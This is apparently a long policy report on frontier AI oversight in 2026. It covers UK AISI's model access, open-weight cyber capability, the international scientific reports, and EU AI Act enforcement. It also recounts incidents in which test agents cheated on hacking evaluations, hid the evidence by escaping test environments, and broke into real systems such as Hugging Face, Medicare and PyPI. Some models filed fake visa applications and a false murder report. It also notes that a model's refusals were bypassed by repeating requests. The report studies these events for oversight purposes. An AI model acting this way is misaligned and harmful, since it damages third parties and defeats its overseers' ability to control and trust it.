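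The American position is defensible, because a model that can find weaknesses in government systems is dangerous to share before those weaknesses are fixed, and each additional tester is another possible source of a leak. But British systems face the same attacks, and the British government can't learn from an American review which of its own systems need fixing. The request also set no public deadline for the American tests, so a review could delay British testing past the release date. UK AISI could then test a public product as an ordinary customer, usually with the safeguards on. It could not do even that with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to selected American organisations.

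The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, tried to reassure Parliament in a letter to a committee chair, which ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. This meant that Anthropic had not singled out Britain, but also that no foreign laboratory could check the American tests.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped its request after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the absence of Mythos 5.1 to the request, although neither Anthropic nor the White House appears to have confirmed this publicly. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it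 was unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included.

When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also said he was very confident the tests would go ahead, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

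Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but the institute went without Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days after that model's launch. Access had resumed in practice by the autumn, at least with OpenAI, which confirmed in December that UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. The arrangement is still voluntary, and the institute has not asked for compulsory powers over developers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of Narayan's announcement, says the institute does not want to mandate requirements and would rather help the industry develop common standards.

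### Models that anyone can test

Open-weight models let a laboratory avoid this dependence. In July 2026 UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models from American companies. It measures the gap by finding the leading closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two release dates. It puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

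The range of 4 to 7 months comes from two different tests:

| Open-weight model | Match on 70 short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The headline figure overstates the ability of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

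Another laboratory could check this work without anyone's permission. CAISI, the American institute, also tested GLM-5.2 and found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. That fits the British estimate, although CAISI measured much more than hacking. Smaller institutes could also afford the tests if they had a suitable cyber range. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with V4-Pro.

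But an outside laboratory usually tests an open-weight model after its developer has published the weights, when nobody can withdraw them. Safeguards are also easy to remove from such a model. When V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's tasks, the testers got it to comply just by repeating the request a few times. Measuring the gap is useful because it tells defenders roughly how long they have before abilities now behind a company's safeguards become available without them.

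By December the NCSC was citing a lag of 4 to 6 months between frontier and open-weight models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the lag stayed constant, the first open-weight model to match it would arrive between January and March 2027. Haigh expected open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. However, UK AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its comparison whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

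## International scientific reports on AI

An official would have to read hundreds of documents to keep up with frontier AI, including UK AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models. Two international bodies read these documents for governments and summarize them in periodic reports, but don't test models themselves. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which dates from the first AI safety summit in 2023. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), which started work in 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel.

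### The International AI Safety Report

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Bengio and colleagues explain that the writers had full discretion over the text, so no government could delete any of it. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel of members nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers considered the comments but did not have to accept them. Staff from UK AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat.

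The printed list of nominating bodies names 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities.

The report draws on evidence published before December 2025 and makes no policy recommendations. An asterisk marks references from AI companies. In the report's table of example models, 11 of the 12 language systems have an asterisk, because developers usually write the main document about their models. Eighteen firms reviewed the draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Excluding everyone with industry ties would mean losing expertise, as it would with WHO's influenza advisers.

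The second edition is narrower than the first. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI ability and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid overlap with the UN. It adds four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress.

A yearly report proved too slow for this subject. According to Bengio and colleagues, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew within a year from under 10 minutes of human work to about half an hour. A minister relying on the January 2025 edition at the end of that year would have underestimated the agents roughly threefold. The team therefore published two shorter "Key Updates" between the editions:

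- October 2025, on new capabilities and what they meant for risk;
- November 2025, on technical safeguards and companies' risk management.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Panel with resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. An earlier draft proposed two bodies, a committee of 40 members elected by the Assembly and a group of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. Governments agreed on a single panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any country.

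After an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40 names, and the Assembly appointed them to the Panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States, which has more frontier developers than any other country, is also missing from the Safety Report's list of nominating countries.

The Assembly appoints the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but their findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the Panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The Panel must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy without prescribing any, and it can add thematic briefs on urgent issues. It covers all non-military AI, so most of its work has little to do with frontier models. For example, the Panel found in its preliminary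 report that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis". *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) highlights this as an error that could be fatal.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The panel wrote the report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, so delegates had little time to prepare. Those who read neither English nor French had only the executive summary, which the panel issued in all six UN languages. A fuller report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

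The main warning about frontier models was that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quotes the sentence "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." The warning was accurate, but when it appeared on 1 July, agents at OpenAI had probably been violating instructions for weeks. The Panel later dated this activity to between May and July. It could not have known about it on 1 July because it relies on what others have published, and OpenAI itself had not yet identified the activity.

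### A brief in ten weeks

The Panel reacted much faster to the incident itself. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility five days later. The Panel published a thematic brief on the break-in on 21 September, about ten weeks after it happened.

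The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long expected this to require a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the developer wanted), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his statement on the release, Bengio said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

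A passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* explains that developers can often fix mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge or skill by making a system more capable, but that greater capability makes the problem worse when a system competently pursues the wrong goal, because the system gets better at reaching it. The Panel puts the Hugging Face incident in the second category. The agents cheated on a test of their hacking ability and hid the evidence by escaping from the test environment and breaking into real systems.

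The Panel draws two lessons from this. The ordinary one is that basic security failed in several places at once, including network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, and monitoring. The evidence for this is strong, since it includes disclosures by the two companies involved, which had little to gain from exaggerating their own failures. The more alarming lesson is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. This lesson is more open to dispute, because it depends partly on interpreting what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other.

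The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It reviews practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, but makes no recommendations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern.

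The Panel relied on the companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, the non-profit whose software data UK AISI also uses. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduces part of METR's summary. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another research group, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Without the visit, which required OpenAI's permission, the Panel would have had to rely on the companies' own accounts of the incident.

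### How old the evidence was

The documents differ greatly in how current their evidence was on the day they appeared:

| Document | Published | Newest evidence | Age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, second edition | February 2026 | Cut-off at the end of November 2025 | About 2 months |
| Panel's preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | Totals for 2025; a benchmark score from 2026 | 6 months; under 6 months |
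| Panel's thematic brief | 21 September 2026 | OpenAI's technical report of 26 August | 26 days |

The Safety Report covered developments close to its cut-off date. One of its example models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had been public for only about eleven weeks when the report appeared.

The preliminary report is harder to date. Its counts of notable AI models and its shares of the world's computing power are for 2025, which had ended six months earlier. But Phillips also lists a score of 88% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, up from 19% a year before. That must be a 2026 result, because the best models were still scoring around 40% in December 2025.

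Two months from evidence cutoff to publication is quick for a report with over 100 contributors, but people keep using the report until the next edition. If that comes a year later, the evidence will be 14 months old by then. At UK AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon for hacking tasks grows by about a third in two months (2^(2/4.7) ≈ 1.34) and almost eightfold in 14 (2^(14/4.7) ≈ 7.9). Most of the error therefore comes from the interval between editions, and writing the report faster would help only a little.

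The brief was so current because it covered a single incident that others had already investigated, and because the Panel published it as an "advance unedited version", to be corrected later. The same method would not work for a general account of frontier AI, or for an incident that nobody outside the company had examined.

The longer reports depend on others in the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. They can't correct this weakness with tests of their own. The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the Panel's judgement that the institutions needed for independent assessments "remain embryonic". If those institutions lose access to new models, as UK AISI did for part of 2026, both reports will have to rely more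 on developers.

### Consensus and speed

People often compare these bodies to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC assessments take more than five years, and governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Neither AI body needs governments' approval, which weakens critics' objection that scientific panels on AI will be just as slow. The AI bodies spend their time on reading, drafting and review.

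Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) wrote the Oxford proposal *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* while states were still negotiating the panel's founding resolution. They tried to keep a role for governments while avoiding delay. They suggested four working groups, covering capabilities and risks, wider impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each would publish a report and an update six months later, and could issue special reports whenever something important happened. Drafts would become public as soon as the working group approved them, and final versions would follow after consultation with a central committee of experts.

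A council of 40 states would approve only the annual report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority (27 votes). A single state could add a footnote of dissent but could not block the report. Blocking it would take 14 states. The experts drafting the report would still need consensus among themselves, which the proposal makes easier by letting them include every credible position on a disputed point.

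If new evidence came out every six months, the oldest information in use would be about 8 months old instead of 14. The hacking horizon would have grown a little over threefold in those 8 months, so anyone who took the report as a description of current models would still be making a large error.

The Panel's thematic briefs closely resemble the special reports in this proposal. But governments did not create the council, which may be a disadvantage. Morse and colleagues argue that states are more likely to publicise a report and act on it if they have approved it. The IPCC's slow procedure has this benefit, because governments find it awkward to reject a text they accepted line by line.

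### Politics presented as science

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, thinks the Panel's claim to be purely scientific conceals political choices. In its preliminary report, the Panel warns that a few firms in a few countries control AI, yet it favours spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, which would have to buy much of it from those firms. The Panel hardly discusses whether a country should adopt AI at all. McNeil also doubts that promising to balance optimism and pessimism makes the analysis neutral, since someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk.

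He is right about the choices, and the Panel's leaders sometimes state theirs openly. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel, saying "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", a claim no measurement could settle. The criticism matters less for narrow findings, such as whether agents bypassed a network restriction, because people who disagree about development policy can still agree on what the logs record.

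Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a different complaint about the thematic brief. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that it treats a company's negligence as a mysterious property of its models. They say the system "did exactly what it was built to do", because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, left the rules weak and removed the legitimate ways to succeed, so the agents took harmful shortcuts. They want more emphasis on legal liability, which would not depend on accepting contested claims about catastrophe.

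Tucker and colleagues also object that the brief treats the agents' messages as if people had written them. One passage says some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues argue that such messages show only what output was plausible given the training data and the context.

The brief already addresses part of this. It calls words like "goal" and "cheat" shorthand for observable behaviour and attributes that behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and access. It also discusses liability, including the difficulty of proving what caused the harm and the possibility of losses too large for one firm to pay. A court would need much the same technical reconstruction that the Panel used, so liability and investigation are not really alternatives.

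The disagreement about motives has practical consequences. If poor security explains the incident, better isolation should prevent most repeats. If training produced agents inclined to get around restrictions, isolation will work only until the agents are capable enough to defeat it. One incident is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. Surveillance can proceed without an answer, because it is possible to count how often agents break out of test environments without knowing why they do it.

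### Two reports with one chair

The Safety Report and the Panel overlap more than their division of labour suggests. Both warn governments, in almost the same words, that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to act on. The Safety Report narrowed its scope to frontier risks so that it would complement the Panel's work, but the Panel then wrote its first brief on a frontier risk.

The Safety Report and the Panel serve different purposes. The Safety Report can go into technical detail with a large team of specialists, while the Panel has a mandate from the General Assembly, where every country has a vote. This is a better reason for having both than the possibility that they will confirm each other's conclusions. Such agreement is useful when two groups examine the same evidence independently, but Bengio leads both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

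The Safety Report and the Panel define loss of control differently. The Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and its February edition judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. The Panel's definition requires only that people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop a system. An incident in which agents escaped for some days before their developer stopped them would fall outside the Safety Report's definition but might well meet the Panel's, so counts of cases would depend on the definition used.

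### What governments did with the reports

It is hard to find a decision that any of these documents changed. The Safety Report has reached ministers. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a session on 20 February at which Bengio discussed the report with Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and UK AISI's then director, Adam Beaumont. The report may well have influenced what officials believe, but as far as the public record shows, no government has cited it as the reason for adopting or dropping a measure.

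The preliminary report gave delegates in Geneva a common starting point, as the Panel had intended. The Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot set binding rules, so the report had no immediate decision to influence.

The thematic brief was better timed, coming out as world leaders gathered in New York. On the same day, a group of governments declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* attributes this declaration to 22 countries. It seems to be the call for mandatory testing that 21 countries and the European Commission made in September. The brief probably did not cause the declaration, since governments rarely negotiate such a text in a day, but both responded to the incidents of that summer.

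UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed the brief that evening and encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage further with the Panel. He also noted the governments' call to explore an institution that could convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The Panel currently cannot require laboratories to share unpublished test results, and governments have no deadline for responding to its findings.

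## The European Union's AI Office and compulsory reporting

The European Commission can require a developer to hand over unpublished test results, and can fine one that refuses. No other international body has this power over frontier models. This power comes from the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024 and which applies in all its member countries. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities deal with most other AI products. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

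### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common estimate of this total is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, from the Network's first joint exercise, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold, though the model was released in 2024 and is now far behind the frontier.

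Article 52 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. The reason, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that developers allocate computing power well in advance. Notification can therefore be due before training finishes, when there is no complete model to test. A developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative, and it must publish a list of those with systemic risk.

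### What the Commission can demand

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, separate from the UN's, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) shows that an alert needs the votes of a majority of members, which is at least 31. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but Article 90 does not require it to and sets no deadline for its response.

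The Commission can also request information without an alert. Article 91 lets it demand the documents a developer must keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. Each request has to state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to extend to the weights, the source code and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the tests, since the developer could use the logs to train its next model on the test questions.

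Unlike the AI Office, UK AISI can get such access only if the developer agrees. But the AI Office must consult a board of member states before each evaluation, and Article 92 does not require it to test every new model.

When an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Article 93 also lets it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, before opening formal proceedings for a fine.

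ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, that is 600 million. The Commission must show intent or negligence, and must allow the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings.

### The Code of Practice

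The Act doesn't specify how many days "without undue delay" means, or how large a change to a model requires a new risk assessment. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides much of this detail. Independent experts wrote its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Bengio, who leads both international scientific reports, chaired one of the working groups. A developer that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

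The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's Arabic-language report on the Act's enforcement (2026). Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The number of signatories is a poor measure of coverage, because many of them do not build frontier models. The European Commission's alphabetical list (2025), for example, begins with Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions, neither of which is a known frontier developer.

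The main document under the chapter is the Model Report, in which a developer explains why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. The developer must give the report to the AI Office by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The Office therefore has no guaranteed time to read the report before the public can use the model.

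A developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the report's justification. Further training, new tools or more computing time per answer can do this. So can a new use of the model, a serious incident or near miss with the same or a similar model, or research showing that the original tests were misleading.

If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. If something else prompts the update, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish both. It must then give the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it internally.

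Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if another model will become their most capable within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

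| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It must send further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it. Developers have more time to report a death than a hacked server, presumably because a cyberattack can spread while officials wait.

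Latham & Watkins, another law firm, criticises the Code for leaving open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. The Code is particularly weak on near misses. If a developer's agent tried and failed to break into a hospital's network, the developer might have to update its Model Report but would not have to file an incident report.

### One model through a year

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code releases its most capable model in the EU. In month 3 it releases a further-trained version that is better at hacking. In month 5 it adds a tool that lets the model run programs on a user's computer, and in month 8 an agent using the model breaks into a company's servers.

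| Time | Event | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The planned training will exceed 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission | 2 weeks after this becomes known |
| Release | The model goes on sale | Full risk assessment and Model Report | Assessment before release, report by release day |
| Month 3 | Further training improves hacking | New assessment and updated report | Before the new version's release |
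| Month 5 | The model can run programs | New assessment and updated report | Before the tool's release |
| Month 8 | Break-in at a company | Incident report and updated Model Report | 5 days for the initial incident report, a "reasonable" time for the update |
| Month 12 | A year since release | Review of the developer's general safety framework | 12 months after release, or earlier if there is cause |

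The new assessments in months 3 and 5 can reuse any parts of the old one that still hold. The tool requires a new assessment even though the weights stay the same, because it changes what the model can do. If a customer had built the tool instead, the developer would have to update its report only after learning that the model's use had changed materially.

Suppose the break-in happens on day 0 and the developer discovers its model's role on day 9. The initial report is due by day 14 and the next one by day 42. If the developer resolves the incident on day 50, the final report is due by day 110. A developer that took two months to notice would still be on time if it reported within the next five days. The 24-hour limit in the international health rules has a similar weakness.

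The six-month rule never triggers an update in this example because each update restarts the six-month period. Without the changes and the incident, the developer could have used the exemption for unchanged models and sent no further Model Report all year.

Many changes trigger no immediate update. If the training in month 3 had only made the model more polite, and the tool in month 5 had been a calculator, neither would have undermined the case for the model's safety. A price cut, a new name or a stricter filter wouldn't undermine it either. The developer would still have to keep its technical documentation current under Article 53, but the AI Office would see it only on request.

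The developer decides which changes are material. A series of small updates could therefore add up to a much more dangerous model without any single update requiring a report. The six-month rule provides some protection against this, because it exempts only models that have not changed at all.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission first used its powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first information requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, so he may have seen the requests himself.

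According to Mondaq, some requests concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

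The requests were compulsory, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91 of the Act, a model's developer "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and can be fined for refusing. The Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, do allow a company to ignore a simple request.

In September, after reports that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, the Commission threatened developers more openly. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, telling developers to "get their house in order" and saying that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission was also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It was therefore probably not yet ready to test a frontier model on its own premises,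 whatever access it could legally demand.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. Arab48 says the replies concerned safety and security, but Mondaq gives the same number for requests about training data. One account may have confused the two, so it is unclear how many frontier developers had to answer questions about safety. Arab48 adds that some requests went to Chinese companies, and that a request does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

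The AI Office has opened more channels for outside reports. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model. Mätzler reports that the Office has also launched a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Whistleblowers could be especially useful, since most of the Office's other information comes from the developers.

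### Whether the Act is enough

In October, Virkkunen said that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, arguing that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission can draw on its 60 experts. The range of risks in the Act supports her view, since developers of the most advanced models must address loss of control and cyber offence, among others (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if enough developers adopt it. Four days after Virkkunen's remarks, about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee the containment of dangerous models, so they evidently did not consider existing law sufficient.

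In a July 2025 statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. A unit of 100 would have at least six people per developer if there were 15 developers, but only one person for every two models if there were 200 models. The statement predates enforcement, so it does not show how well staffed the Office was in late 2026.

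The Act is harder to apply to models that companies use only internally. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law regulates models on the EU market and excludes those still in research and development. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly narrows this gap by stating that the exemption for purely internal use does not cover a model with systemic risk if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

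The Code also asks signatories to assess risks during development. But the Act probably would not apply to an experimental model that an American company ran only in its American offices and never offered in Europe. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing, when a model may not yet be on any market.

The Commission's strongest sanction, a recall, also applies only to the European market. It would achieve little against a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, or against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

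Foreign governments can also limit what the AI Office learns. The Code allows developers to redact parts of a Model Report if national security laws require it. Article 92 contains no such exception for access to a model, but the US might still order an American developer to withhold weights that the EU had ordered it to provide. The US export restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show how such a conflict could arise.

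## The AI incidents of 2026 and the alert systems proposed after them

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The Australian government learned of this only on 10 September, 84 days later. The EU's reporting deadlines do not help Australia. Agents from other tests broke into real computers that spring and summer, and the people concerned learned of each break-in by a different route. By November, governments, scientists and companies had proposed several ways to speed up such warnings.

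### Who noticed, and when

Three cases show how much the routes differed. Attribution here means establishing whose model was responsible.

| | Attack on Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 9–13 July | 18 June | From April |
| First noticed by | Hugging Face | Apparently OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Detection | By 16 July | By 10 September | Second half of July |
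| Attribution | 21 July | By 10 September | Second half of July |
| Notice to those affected | None needed | 10 September | Two of the three companies heard from Anthropic |
| Publication | 16 July; full reports on 26 August | September | 30 July |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion quickly. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that the company recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, starting on 9 July. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without being able to name the attacker, and OpenAI identified its own models a few days later. The public warning came seven days after the first recovered action, and the developer was named five days after that. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack from its own servers, but linking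 it to a particular test presumably required OpenAI's records.

The news from Hugging Face and OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies. A testing partner's environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python code, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the three companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, and it is unclear how the third found out.

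The earliest of these cases dated from April, at least three months before the public heard of it. Yet the evidence had been in Anthropic's own records since the spring, and the company found all three cases within two weeks of starting to look.

If Anthropic had noticed one of the April cases and published it immediately, OpenAI would have had at least ten weeks to check its own test environments before the attack on Hugging Face. The Medicare access came three weeks before that attack, so a report published two weeks later would still have left a week to act. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have used the time. But disclosure did lead at least one other developer to investigate, and in August Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark had also broken into an outside company because of a similar mistake.

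The 84 days in the Medicare case include both the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it then took to tell Australia. A deadline counted from discovery, like the EU's, can shorten only the second delay. If OpenAI noticed the access on 9 September, it reported promptly and the failure was in its monitoring. If it noticed in June, it was slow to report, and with a deadline of a few days, Australia would have received the warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

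Anthropic's July review did not find everything its agents had done. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, an Anthropic test model submitted one visa application through the US State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them. The May application predated the review by two months, so the review either covered other tests or missed it. RMF24's Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* adds that a model sent the Philadelphia police a false murder report, and that Anthropic discovered these incidents at the end of September.

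TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* gives a harsher account, in which Anthropic concealed the false murder report for more than two months before telling the police. The length of the delay may be right, but if Anthropic discovered the incident only in late September, it could not have been concealing it for most of that time. Outsiders cannot easily check when a developer discovered an incident, and a developer that reports one late has an obvious reason to claim a later discovery date.

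### Five proposals in seven weeks

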